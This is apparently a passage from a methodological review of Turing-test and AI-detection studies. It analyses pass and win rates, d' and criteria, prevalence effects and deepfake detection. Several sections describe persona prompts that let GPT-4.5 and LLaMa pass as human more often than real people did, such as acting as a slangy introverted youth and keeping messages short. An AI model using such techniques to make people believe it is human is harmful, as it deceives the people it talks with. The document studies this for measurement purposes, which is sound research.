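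Some later writers turned the 70% into a target for the one-partner test, in which a machine succeeds if judges take it for human at least 30% of the time. The two figures are not equivalent, because the 30% doesn't account for how often judges take real people for machines. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, describe an online game called "Human or Not?" in which people chatted for two minutes with one partner. Players recognised 60% of the bots, so the bots passed as human 40% of the time, well above the 30% target. But players took only 27% of the humans for bots, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.87. Judges with that sensitivity should find the human in 73% of two-partner games, so the same bots would narrowly miss Turing's prediction of at most 70%.

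Few experiments have kept Turing's comparison between a machine and a human who are both impostors. Wellyanto and colleagues come close with a system that imitates one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. In ten rounds, a judge who knew the author chatted with the system and with a friend of the author who was also posing as the author. Judges picked the system as the author in seven of them. In 20 other rounds, judges compared the system with the real author and picked the author 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from an even split, and Wellyanto and colleagues describe both as only suggestive.

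### What each version gains

With a second partner, the judge can compare a human and a machine directly instead of relying only on a mental picture of how people and machines chat. The judge also knows that exactly one partner is a machine in every game, a prevalence of 50%, and so can't call everyone human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give both reasons for expecting the two-partner version to be harder for machines.

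The one-partner version is easier to run because researchers don't need a judge and a human partner online together for every game. It also avoids a problem with the two-partner version, where a machine can win because the person competing with it happened to be curt or strange. Jones and Bergen (2024) cite this advantage to defend their use of one partner in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. A one-partner experiment still needs some games with human partners to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often judges mistake people for machines.

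The two versions also produce different statistics. A pass rate is the share of one-partner games in which judges call a given type of partner human. A win rate is the share of two-partner games in which they pick the machine as the human. Both convert to d':

one partner: d' = z(human pass rate) − z(AI pass rate)

two partners: d' = −√2 × z(win rate)

The one-partner formula is the usual d' formula with the hit rate written as 1 minus the AI pass rate and the false-alarm rate as 1 minus the human pass rate. With one partner or two, a positive d' means judges tend to identify the machine correctly.

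A win rate of 50% in a test with two partners means that judges cannot tell the AI from a person. In a test with one partner, the AI's pass rate has to be compared with the pass rate of real people, and judges cannot tell them apart if the two rates are equal. An AI with a pass rate of 50% is therefore indistinguishable if judges also call half of all real people human. If they recognise 90% of real people, the same 50% gives a d' of 1.28, which means they can partly tell the two apart.

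### GPT-4 with one partner

For a 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A fifth acted as human partners. The rest were judges, who each had one chat of up to five minutes with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen prompted both GPT models to act like a sassy young person who types carelessly, uses some slang and doesn't know much, and delayed the models' replies to imitate typing.

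| Partner | Pass rate | d' against human partners |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 |

Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67%, a gap of 13 points. The title's claim that people "cannot distinguish" GPT-4 from a human rests on comparing 54% with 50%, a difference well within sampling error. But 50% would mean that judges could not tell the two apart only if they had also called half of the real people human. The 13-point gap gives a d' of 0.34, which is small but predicts that judges would find the human in about 60% of two-partner games.

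The paper reports the gap between GPT-4 and people as significant, with z = 2.42 and p = 0.017, but those values seem to belong to the comparison between GPT-3.5 and people. The published percentages and group sizes imply that judges thought 68 of 101 people, 54 of 100 GPT-4 partners and 51 of 101 GPT-3.5 partners were human. Repeating the paper's test on these counts gives z = 2.42 for people against GPT-3.5, but 1.93 for people against GPT-4. The p-value for the GPT-4 comparison is then 0.054, or 0.027 if tested only in the direction Jones and Bergen had predicted.

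The gap is nevertheless well supported, because their 2023 study also found it, with far more data. In that study, 1,979 people played a one-partner game on a public website. The best GPT-4 prompt passed in 49.7% of 855 games, and humans passed in 66% of 793. The difference was highly significant (z = 6.63), with a d' of 0.42.

The two papers draw different conclusions from nearly the same pair of numbers. The 2023 paper considers three thresholds, 30%, 50% and the human pass rate, and calls the results "ambiguous" as to whether GPT-4 can pass. The 2024 paper states that GPT-4 passes. Between the two papers, Jones and Bergen preregistered 50% as the criterion. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing a convenient threshold afterwards, but it doesn't make 50% a measure of indistinguishability. The abstract of the version published later under the same title (Jones, Rathi and colleagues,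 2025) states that judges took GPT-4 for human less often than they did real people.

Jones and Bergen give two reasons for preferring a 50% bar. In their 2024 paper, they argue that it shows whether judges are better than chance at identifying machines, which is what matters to someone wondering who is at the other end of a chat. In their 2023 paper, they say that comparing machines with people may be unfair, because a machine has to deceive while a person only has to be honest. That unfairness matters if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but not if it is meant to measure whether judges can tell the two apart, since honesty may be one of the things that make people recognisable.

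"Chance" is also hard to define in the 2024 experiment, because three of the four partner types were machines. About 75% of judges met a machine, but the instructions said only that the partner would be a human or an AI, chosen at random. A judge who knew the true share and guessed might say "human" a quarter of the time, while one who assumed an even split would say it half the time. Judges called about 48% of all partners human. Comparing GPT-4 with human partners largely avoids this problem, because judges got the same instructions whichever partner they met.

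### ELIZA as a check

A result near 50% might mean only that the judges weren't trying. To guard against this, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA and preregistered a rule that GPT-4 passes only if judges detect ELIZA more often than chance but don't detect GPT-4 more often than chance. Judges called ELIZA an AI in 78% of games, so the check succeeded. As further evidence against guessing, Jones and Bergen note that judges who took GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average.

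The check shows that the experiment could detect a poor imitation, with a d' above 1, but not that it would have detected a better one that was still imperfect. Suppose that judges have a d' of 0.2 against some machine, so they correctly identify the human in 56% of two-partner games. An experiment with 150 games would find this significantly better than chance only about four times in ten, even if it detected ELIZA every time. The usual way to deal with this is an equivalence test, which tests whether any remaining difference is too small to matter.

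ELIZA is also a less predictable baseline than its age suggests. In the 2023 study, it passed 22% of the time, more often than every GPT-3.5 prompt and several GPT-4 prompts. Some players thought it was too bad to be a current AI. Its lack of familiar language-model traits, such as wordiness and eagerness to help, may have misled others.

### GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two partners

For the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw both conversations side by side, had up to five minutes and received no feedback. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

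GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each took the test with two different prompts. The "no-persona" prompt contained an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, along with background such as recent news. The "persona" prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The last column of the table converts the overall win rate to d'.

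| AI partner | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, all games | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

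Judges comparing ELIZA with a person correctly identified the person 77% of the time. When they compared GPT-4.5, using a persona, with a person, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Its d' was therefore nearly as far from zero as ELIZA's, but negative. The judges could tell GPT-4.5 and the person apart but mislabelled them, as did the ordinary participants who judged AI faces for Gray and colleagues.

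Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, take the judges' failure to spot ELIZA more often as a sign that the test environment was unrepresentative. They note that the experiment offered no bonus for correct answers and that people switched between the roles of judge and partner. Jones and Bergen reply that many of those who judged ELIZA to be human had a reason, such as thinking an AI wouldn't be so sarcastic or rude.

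Inattention couldn't have produced the GPT-4.5 result. If all of ELIZA's wins came from judges who picked at random, about 46% of judges were guessing, and they would have chosen GPT-4.5 half the time. For GPT-4.5 to win 73% of games overall, the attentive judges must have chosen it in about 93% of theirs. Random answers pull a win rate towards 50%, so they can make a machine look indistinguishable from people but not more human than them.

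### "Not below 50%" or "equal to 50%"

The 2026 paper uses two standards. Its introduction says that a machine with a 50% win rate against people is indistinguishable from a person. Its abstract and statistical tests treat a machine as passing if its win rate is at least 50%, or more exactly, if it is not significantly below 50%.

GPT-4.5 with a persona easily passes under the second standard, which is sensible for testing deception because a judge who picks the machine three times out of four can't be relied on to find the human. GPT-4.5 fails under the first standard because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that such a result might, in one sense, count as failing a test of indistinguishability.

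They answer that people differ from each other too. If two real people competed, one might be chosen more often for their personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. A machine therefore only has to seem more human than most people do, much as it might write better poems than most people. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 imitates people convincingly. But to show that it falls within the normal human range, we would need to know how often the most convincing people win against other people. The experiment had no games between two humans, and each person played the human partner only four times, too few to measure anyone's win rate.

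The rule "not significantly below 50%" is also easier to meet in a small experiment. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%). With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 53%, so the result was not significantly below chance. Among undergraduates, it won 28% of games and clearly failed.

A Finnish experiment has the same problem with even fewer games. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a two-partner test of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting a less widely used language to make the machine easier to detect. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong, and three were counted as undecided because they had marked their answers as uncertain. The researchers concluded that the model passed because accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. But the confidence interval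 implied by their figures runs from roughly 35% to 68% correct, so it includes a d' of 0.5 in either direction.

The Finnish judges' reasons also suggest that they had some ability to tell AI from human, despite the even split. They gave 178 verdicts, one after every question. When they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, wrong verdicts exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. Right verdicts led by 14 points when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and by 29 when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. The judges chose their own strategies, so these figures can't show that teaching people to use the better ones would help.

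### One average from two populations

With a persona, LLaMa had a win rate of 45% among undergraduates and 65% among Prolific workers, corresponding to d' values of about 0.16 and −0.53. The gap is too large to be explained by chance. The overall win rate of 56% is close to an even split, but it would have been different if Jones and Bergen had recruited the two groups in other proportions.

Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers against all six AI partners. Jones and Bergen suggest that students had more shared knowledge, such as current slang and campus lunch spots, to use in their questions. But the human partners also differed in age. The students averaged about 21 and the Prolific workers about 39, while the persona prompt described a young person who used slang. An AI with that persona may be more likely to pass as the human when its rival is a middle-aged stranger who writes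 in full sentences.

A two-partner test can't separate these explanations, because its single result depends on the judge, the machine and the human competing with it. A one-partner test could help, because it gives the AI and the humans separate pass rates. If students are better at recognising machines, the AI pass rate should be lower among them, and if they are more recognisable as humans, the human pass rate should be higher.

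### More time

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games that judges couldn't end early. 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, so judges still did no better than chance against either model. ELIZA won 17%.

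Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's overall rate in the shorter games was also 56%, but that figure includes undergraduates. Sampling error could account for either drop, and Jones and Bergen recruited the two samples at different times, but both drops are in the direction one would expect if extra time helped judges somewhat. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is harder to interpret because the model changed along with the time limit.

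### Persona prompts

The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, a change of almost 1.4 in d'. In the 2023 study, pass rates for GPT-4 ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt. The 2026 prompt also included an instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters, which gives a judge less evidence. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language models as judges of dialogue, reproduces that prompt.

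Jones and Bergen argue that a pass with such a prompt still counts. Every AI system needs some instructions, and a language model without any would fail trivially because it might admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. These are good arguments for treating the model and its prompt as one system. They also make the claim "GPT-4.5 passes" incomplete without the prompt, because GPT-4.5 lost nearly two-thirds of its games with the simpler one.

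Jones and Bergen's method of choosing the prompt is less of a worry. They tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, then tested the best performers on new participants. Reporting the exploratory results themselves would have exaggerated performance, since the best of many scores is partly luck. The human partners received no comparable instructions, however, which leaves an imbalance. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the machine if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. Researchers could easily test this by giving half of the human partners the persona prompt.

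Segersven and Henttonen reduced the experimenter's role in another way. They showed ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write a prompt for a convincing imitator. They then added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Other researchers can repeat this procedure in another language without inventing a character. However, the length instruction removes a clue that judges would have in an ordinary chat.

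### Why earlier two-partner tests caught the machine

Rahimov and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with two partners, in which judges identified the machine at least 90% of the time. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and judges were right in nine. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and judges identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. These results correspond to d' values of about 1.8 and 2.7. With only ten tests, however, Restrepo Echavarría's result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test.

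Rahimov and colleagues attribute the 97% to the longer conversations. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because judges did no better than chance against a model with a persona even when games lasted 15 minutes instead of five. The models and their instructions probably matter more. Both early tests used versions of GPT-4, and in the 2026 study even the later GPT-4o, without a persona, lost 79% of five-minute games. Restrepo Echavarría's judges said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the human's. A persona that avoids showing off knowledge removes this clue. No experiment has varied the model, the prompt and the time separately, so we can't tell how much of the difference each explains.

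### The same model in both versions

Rahimov and colleagues tested one very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats, which should be the best way to isolate the effect of a second partner. Judges' accuracy rose from 44% with one partner to 71% with two when the model was instructed to behave like a person, and from 68% to 93% when it was not. They conclude that the two-partner test makes it much harder for a machine to deceive people.

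But the two versions also differed in several other ways. One-partner games lasted two minutes, while two-partner games lasted five. Only the two-partner version used a quiz to remove inattentive participants and offered judges a bonus for a correct answer. The human partner also earned the bonus if the judge was right, and so had a reason to help.

Every partner in the one-partner version was a machine, so the 44% and 68% are hit rates with no false-alarm rate to compare them with. The two-partner results with a persona correspond to a d' of 0.78. Judges with that sensitivity would recognise 44% of machines in a one-partner test if they mistook about 17% of people for machines. Without a persona, d' is 2.10, and judges would recognise 68% of machines if they mistook 5% of people for machines. Neither false-alarm rate is implausible, so the whole rise in accuracy could have occurred without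 judges becoming any better at telling the model from a person. Adding human partners to the one-partner version, and giving both versions the same time limit and bonus, would make it possible to test this.

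## Setting the share of AI items and what judges are told about it

In the one-partner games that Rahimov and colleagues ran, every partner was a machine, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right every time. The share of items that are AI, called the prevalence, affects how often judges are right, how much evidence they should require before answering "AI", and how far an "AI" answer can be trusted.

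### The share in the test, in the judge's mind and in the world

The researcher sets the share of AI items in a test, but the judge's belief about that share may be wrong. Outside the test, the share depends on where the items come from, even for the same task. In breast cancer screening, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, about 0.5% of images may show cancer, but the share is much higher among images sent to a radiologist after a suspicious earlier screening. Similarly, AI essays are probably rarer in a whole class than among essays a colleague has already queried.

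The share in the test changes raw accuracy by simple arithmetic. If p is the share of AI items,

accuracy = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The imagined judge from the beginning, who flags 50% of AI texts and 16% of human ones, has a d' of 0.99 and a criterion of 0.50 in every row of this table.

| AI share in the test | The judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "human" |
|---|---|---|
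| 5% | 82% | 95% |
| 20% | 77% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% | 20% |
| 95% | 52% | 5% |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 52% although the judge does nothing differently. When AI texts are rare, the judge is also less accurate than someone who calls everything human. Averaging the percentage of AI items the judge gets right with the percentage of human items the judge gets right avoids the problem, because the average is 67% in every row.

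The table assumes that the judge keeps the same cut-off throughout. A judge who knew the share would do better to move it.

### The most accurate cut-off

According to *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an ideal detector facing equal numbers of AI and human texts chooses whichever source was more likely to produce the text. When the numbers are unequal, it first multiplies each likelihood by that source's share of the texts.

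Put the mean of the human curve at 0 and the mean of the AI curve at d', both with a standard deviation of 1. At evidence x, the height of the human curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2) and the height of the AI curve to e^(−(x − d')²/2). Dividing the AI height by the human height gives e^(d'x − d'²/2). The judge should say "AI" when p times the AI height exceeds (1 − p) times the human height. Taking logarithms, that happens when d'x − d'²/2 is greater than ln((1 − p)/p), so

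best cut-off = d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d'

The best value of the criterion, c, is ln((1 − p)/p)/d', where p is the share of AI items and c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, d'/2. It is zero when half the items are AI. When fewer are, it is positive and grows as d' shrinks, because a judge with weak evidence should rely more on the share.

Suppose d' is 1 and 5% of the texts are AI. ln(0.95/0.05) is 2.94, so the most accurate judge possible at this sensitivity would set the cut-off 3.44 standard deviations above the human mean, which is 2.44 above the AI mean. That judge would identify only 0.7% of the AI texts, but would still get 76% of pairs right.

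In 10,000 texts, this judge flags about 4 of the 500 AI texts and about 3 of the 9,500 human ones, which gives roughly one more correct answer than calling everything human. Finding that 99% of AI texts went undetected under these conditions would therefore be almost no evidence about whether readers can tell AI and human texts apart. Better judges have more reason to flag texts as AI, as the table shows for a 5% share.

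| d' | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically none | practically none | 64% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.7% | 92% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.7% | 98% |

### How often an "AI" verdict is right

A judge could instead keep the neutral cut-off that works best when half the texts are AI. With a d' of 1, that judge flags 69% of AI texts and 31% of human ones. In the same 10,000 texts, the judge correctly flags 346 AI texts and wrongly flags 2,931 human ones, so an "AI" verdict is right only about 11% of the time. A "human" verdict is right 98% of the time, but 95% of the texts are human anyway.

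Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The odds that a flagged text is AI are the odds before anyone read it, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds are 1/19 × 69/31, or about 0.12, a probability of about 10.5%.

The share of AI items also affects how often a software detector's flags are correct. Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and passes 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI, 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are AI, only about 16% of its flags are correct, because there are far more human essays to flag by mistake.

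Schnell points out that a detector's "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score or an estimate of how many sentences seem AI-like, rather than a probability. Even a genuine probability depends on the collection used to calibrate it. Suppose 98% was correct in a collection that was half AI. If the essays in a class otherwise resemble those in the collection, the same evidence would justify about 72% where 5% of the essays are AI, and 33% where 1% are.

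### Counting the cost of mistakes

So far a missed AI text has counted as much as a false accusation. If a false accusation is worse, the judge should demand more evidence, and the formula needs only one more term:

best cut-off = d'/2 + [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false accusation/cost of a miss)]/d'

Suppose a teacher has a d' of 1 and considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss. Even if half the essays are AI, the best cut-off is 2.80, which flags only about 4% of the AI essays and 0.3% of the human ones.

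A low share of fakes can also be offset by the greater harm of missing one. A bank that checks callers' voices may think that letting through one cloned voice is as bad as troubling 19 genuine customers. If 5% of calls are fake, the neutral cut-off is then best, even though the bank would question 31% of genuine callers. An "AI" verdict would be right 11% of the time, which may be enough to justify a second check but would be a poor basis for punishment.

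Researchers can't tell from a measured criterion which of these considerations moved it. In the study of social media posts by Shen and colleagues, participants leaned towards calling content human-made. They may have expected little AI content, or disliked accusing people, or both. Researchers can influence how much each kind of error matters to participants by paying different amounts for the two kinds of correct answer. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

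### Rare targets and missed tumours

People become more cautious when targets are rare, at least in some tasks. The best-known evidence comes from an artificial baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. As *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

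Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets on 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets on 40% to 60%. Criteria were much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.80 on a standardised scale, while sensitivity did not differ significantly. The 1.80 is scaled by the variation in the data and is not in units of c, so it can't be compared directly with the ideal shift. It may also be too large, because smaller studies reported bigger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

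The effect also seems to occur in medical practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in the session. The session differed from clinical work in more than prevalence, but a laboratory test in which half the cases were cancers would clearly have overstated how many cancers radiologists catch in ordinary practice.

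Searching an image for a small object differs somewhat from judging whether AI wrote a text. A searcher can give up too early, and people who repeatedly answer "absent" may press the key out of habit. However, researchers have also found the effect with single items that need no search. *You shall not pass*, which tested the detection of fake IDs, also supports the explanation that people shift their criterion.

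Changing the question can largely remove the low-prevalence effect. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which the effect shrank dramatically when people picked the object most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. As in a paired test, they always had to choose something, so they couldn't default to saying "absent".

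### When rarity makes people less strict

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots for the other. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

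The first study had only 21 usable participants, but six more studies found the same result. People still showed the effect when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to stay consistent, or offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. It appeared whether the share of blue dots fell gradually or abruptly, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. Levari and colleagues also found it when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

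In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain much of the disagreement. They gave the same 51 people the dot task with and without feedback on each answer, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. After the cut, people became stricter about what counted as blue if they were getting feedback, and less strict if they weren't. Their d' stayed largely unchanged in both conditions.

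They suggest that people without feedback can monitor only their own answers, so someone who notices that they keep saying "not blue" may start saying "blue" more often to compensate. Feedback shows people their errors, and when blue dots are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so people become more cautious about saying "blue". In a second experiment with shapes, people who had just finished the task with feedback stayed cautious in the version without it.

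Some visual search studies find that people become more cautious when targets are rare even without feedback, though Caruso and colleagues estimate that the shift is considerably larger when people learn the right answer after every trial. They also describe an experiment on spotting cancerous blood cells in which rarity made both novices and experts more cautious with feedback, but did not significantly shift either group without it.

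In AI detection, the effect of a low share of AI items therefore depends on what judges learn about their mistakes. A teacher rarely finds out whether a suspicious essay was written by AI, so it is unsafe to assume that the teacher's cut-off moves towards the ideal one as AI essays become rarer.

### Political deepfakes at 20% and 80%

An experiment with AI fakes found a shift like the one Levari and colleagues describe. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, using real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the third experiment, 1,006 people each judged 20 speeches, presented as transcripts, silent videos, audio clips or full videos. In half the design, 4 of the 20 speeches were fabricated, and in the other half, 16 were.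 Participants received no feedback and were not told what share of the speeches was fabricated.

The share of fabricated speeches had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, and the abstract reports no significant effect on "discernment". But participants said "fabricated" less readily when fabricated speeches were common, which made them 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones.

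The two changes almost cancel out. With real and fabricated speeches weighted equally, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which suggests that people's ability to tell them apart barely changed. Equal weighting gives a better check than overall accuracy, which weights fabricated speeches at 20% in one condition and 80% in the other.

Accuracy across the four formats averaged about 65%, which corresponds to a d' of roughly 0.8. At that level, the ideal criterion falls by about 3.6 as the share of fakes rises from 20% to 80%. Participants' criterion instead rose by somewhat less than 0.2. They could hardly have matched the ideal without knowing the share, but the result shows that changing the mix of items alone doesn't make people behave as they would if AI were really that rare or common. The criterion may have risen because participants were trying to use both answers about equally often,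 or because the many obvious fakes made subtler ones look real by comparison.

The other experiments give some evidence about the effect of telling judges the share. In the first, Groh and colleagues told participants that half the speeches were fabricated and gave feedback after each answer. In the second, they did neither, and 60% of the videos were fabricated. People correctly accepted 85% of the real Biden and Trump videos in the first experiment and 86% of the same videos in the second. These results show no sign that disclosure and feedback together made people much more suspicious of real speeches, but so many things changed between the experiments that opposite effects could have cancelled out.

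The fifth experiment tested whether people suspected fabrication without being asked about it directly. Two hundred people saw, heard or read ten speeches and wrote down what came to mind. The researchers recorded whether each response expressed suspicion that the speech was fabricated. Some participants saw an obvious deepfake at the start, in which a man's face and glasses visibly transform, and the rest saw it at the end. Seeing it first raised false suspicions of real speeches by 6.3 points. It also raised correct suspicions by 7.4 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Seeing the deepfake first made people more suspicious in general, but there was no evidence that it made them better at telling real speeches from fabricated ones.

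Without being prompted, participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones, which gives a d' of 1.10 and a strict criterion of about 1.0. When the third experiment asked people directly about videos drawn from the same set of speeches, they were right 74% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.3 if they favored neither answer. Sensitivity therefore seems to have been fairly similar with and without prompting. The comparison is rough because the participants were different people and free comments are not the same as yes/no answers.

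### Telling language models the share

Groh and colleagues changed the share of fakes without telling the judges. Laubrock, who used language models as judges, isolated the effect of the stated share by keeping the texts the same and adding a sentence to the prompt that put the share of AI texts at 20%, 50% or 80%. The experiment covered six base models, trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions.

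Telling judges that 80% of the texts are AI-written, rather than 20%, changes the starting odds of "AI" from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1. A judge who fully believes the stated share should therefore multiply the odds by 16 for every text. Laubrock measures this change in natural logarithms, where the ideal shift is ln 16, or 2.77.

The base models moved too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, or 6% to 51% of the ideal. Five of the six post-trained models moved too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. The largest of these shifts multiplies the odds by more than 50,000, while the ideal shift multiplies them by 16. The exception, OLMo 3 Think, moved by 1.21, about the same as its base model.

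Part of the overreaction comes from a general tendency towards extreme answers, since the post-trained models' answers also varied more from text to text. Relative to that variation, the stated share still had more influence after post-training in five of the six families, but the difference from the base models was smaller. Stating the same shares in a different order can also change the criterion. When the prompt gave the human share first, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2, though both were still above the ideal.

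Laubrock compared the 20% and 80% prompts in 72 combinations of model, text collection and answer order. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards "AI" at the higher share. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so no shift could be measured. Sensitivity (d') changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically reliable in 28 cases. Signal detection theory therefore describes these judges fairly well, but not perfectly.

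A language model used as a judge may not correctly combine a stated share of AI items with the evidence in the text. It is safer to leave the share out of the prompt, record the model's relative probabilities for "AI" and "human", and calibrate a cut-off on separate texts with known sources.

### Choosing and reporting the share

An even split of AI and human items is usually best for measuring sensitivity. With 200 items and a 5% AI share, a judge's hit rate would be estimated from only ten AI items. If the true hit rate were 50%, the standard error of that estimate would be 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for the 100 AI items in an even split. An even split also makes raw accuracy easier to interpret.

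The criterion measured in such a test is a poor predictor of how people behave where AI is rare. Confidence ratings can show how a stricter cut-off would perform, but not which cut-off people would adopt. To find that out, researchers need a second condition with a realistic share of AI items, enough judges to make up for the few AI items each one sees, and the same feedback that people would get in practice. If judges learn the answer after every item, the test will probably overestimate the caution of people who normally never learn it.

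Telling judges the share of AI items gives them all the same information, which helps when the aim is to measure their ability or compare them with an ideal judge. Otherwise, each judge guesses the share and their criteria differ as a result, which lowers a d' calculated from pooled answers. If the aim is to see how people behave in ordinary life, judges shouldn't be told the share, because people don't normally know it. In a two-partner Turing test, judges know the share from the rules.

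It is better to tell judges the chance that each item is AI, and to draw each item independently with that chance. A judge who knows that exactly 10 of 20 texts are AI can use their earlier answers to work out how many AI texts should be left. Disclosing the share may also affect people less than researchers expect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes the evidence as inconclusive, and cites two studies in which stating the likelihood of a target made no significant difference because people relied on experience. Asking judges at the end what share they thought was AI takes one question and shows whether they believed what they were told.

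A published study should give the number of AI and human items, what judges knew about the share of AI items, and whether they received feedback. Groh and colleagues list all three for each of their experiments. Hit and false-alarm rates for each judge are also useful, but *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of how well people detect AI content, found that most studies gave only the proportion of correct answers pooled across judges.

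If a study reports separately how often judges flag AI items and how often they flag human items, readers can work out what proportion of flagged items would be AI-made at any share of AI items they consider realistic. In the second experiment by Groh and colleagues, for example, people recognised 72% of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices and wrongly flagged 14% of the real Biden and Trump videos. If both rates stayed the same where 5% of such videos were fake, about 21% of the flagged videos would be fake.

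## Wording the question, warning the judges and training them

Telling judges that many items are AI-made can make them more likely to answer "AI". A warning about deepfakes, training in spotting them or a different set of answer buttons can do the same, and can also change how well judges tell AI from human work. If judges catch more AI items after a warning, they may have become better at telling the two apart or just more likely to answer "AI". To find out which, researchers also need to measure how often judges mistake human items for AI.

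### More suspicious or more skilled

Suppose a colleague warns the imagined judge that AI writing is everywhere. The judge used to flag 50% of AI texts and 16% of human ones, and now flags 69% and 31%. In z-values, the hit rate rises from 0 to 0.50 and the false-alarm rate from −0.99 to −0.50. Both rise by about half a standard deviation, so d' stays at about 1 and the judge is no better at telling the texts apart. But c falls from 0.50 to 0 because the judge has lowered the cut-off for flagging a text.

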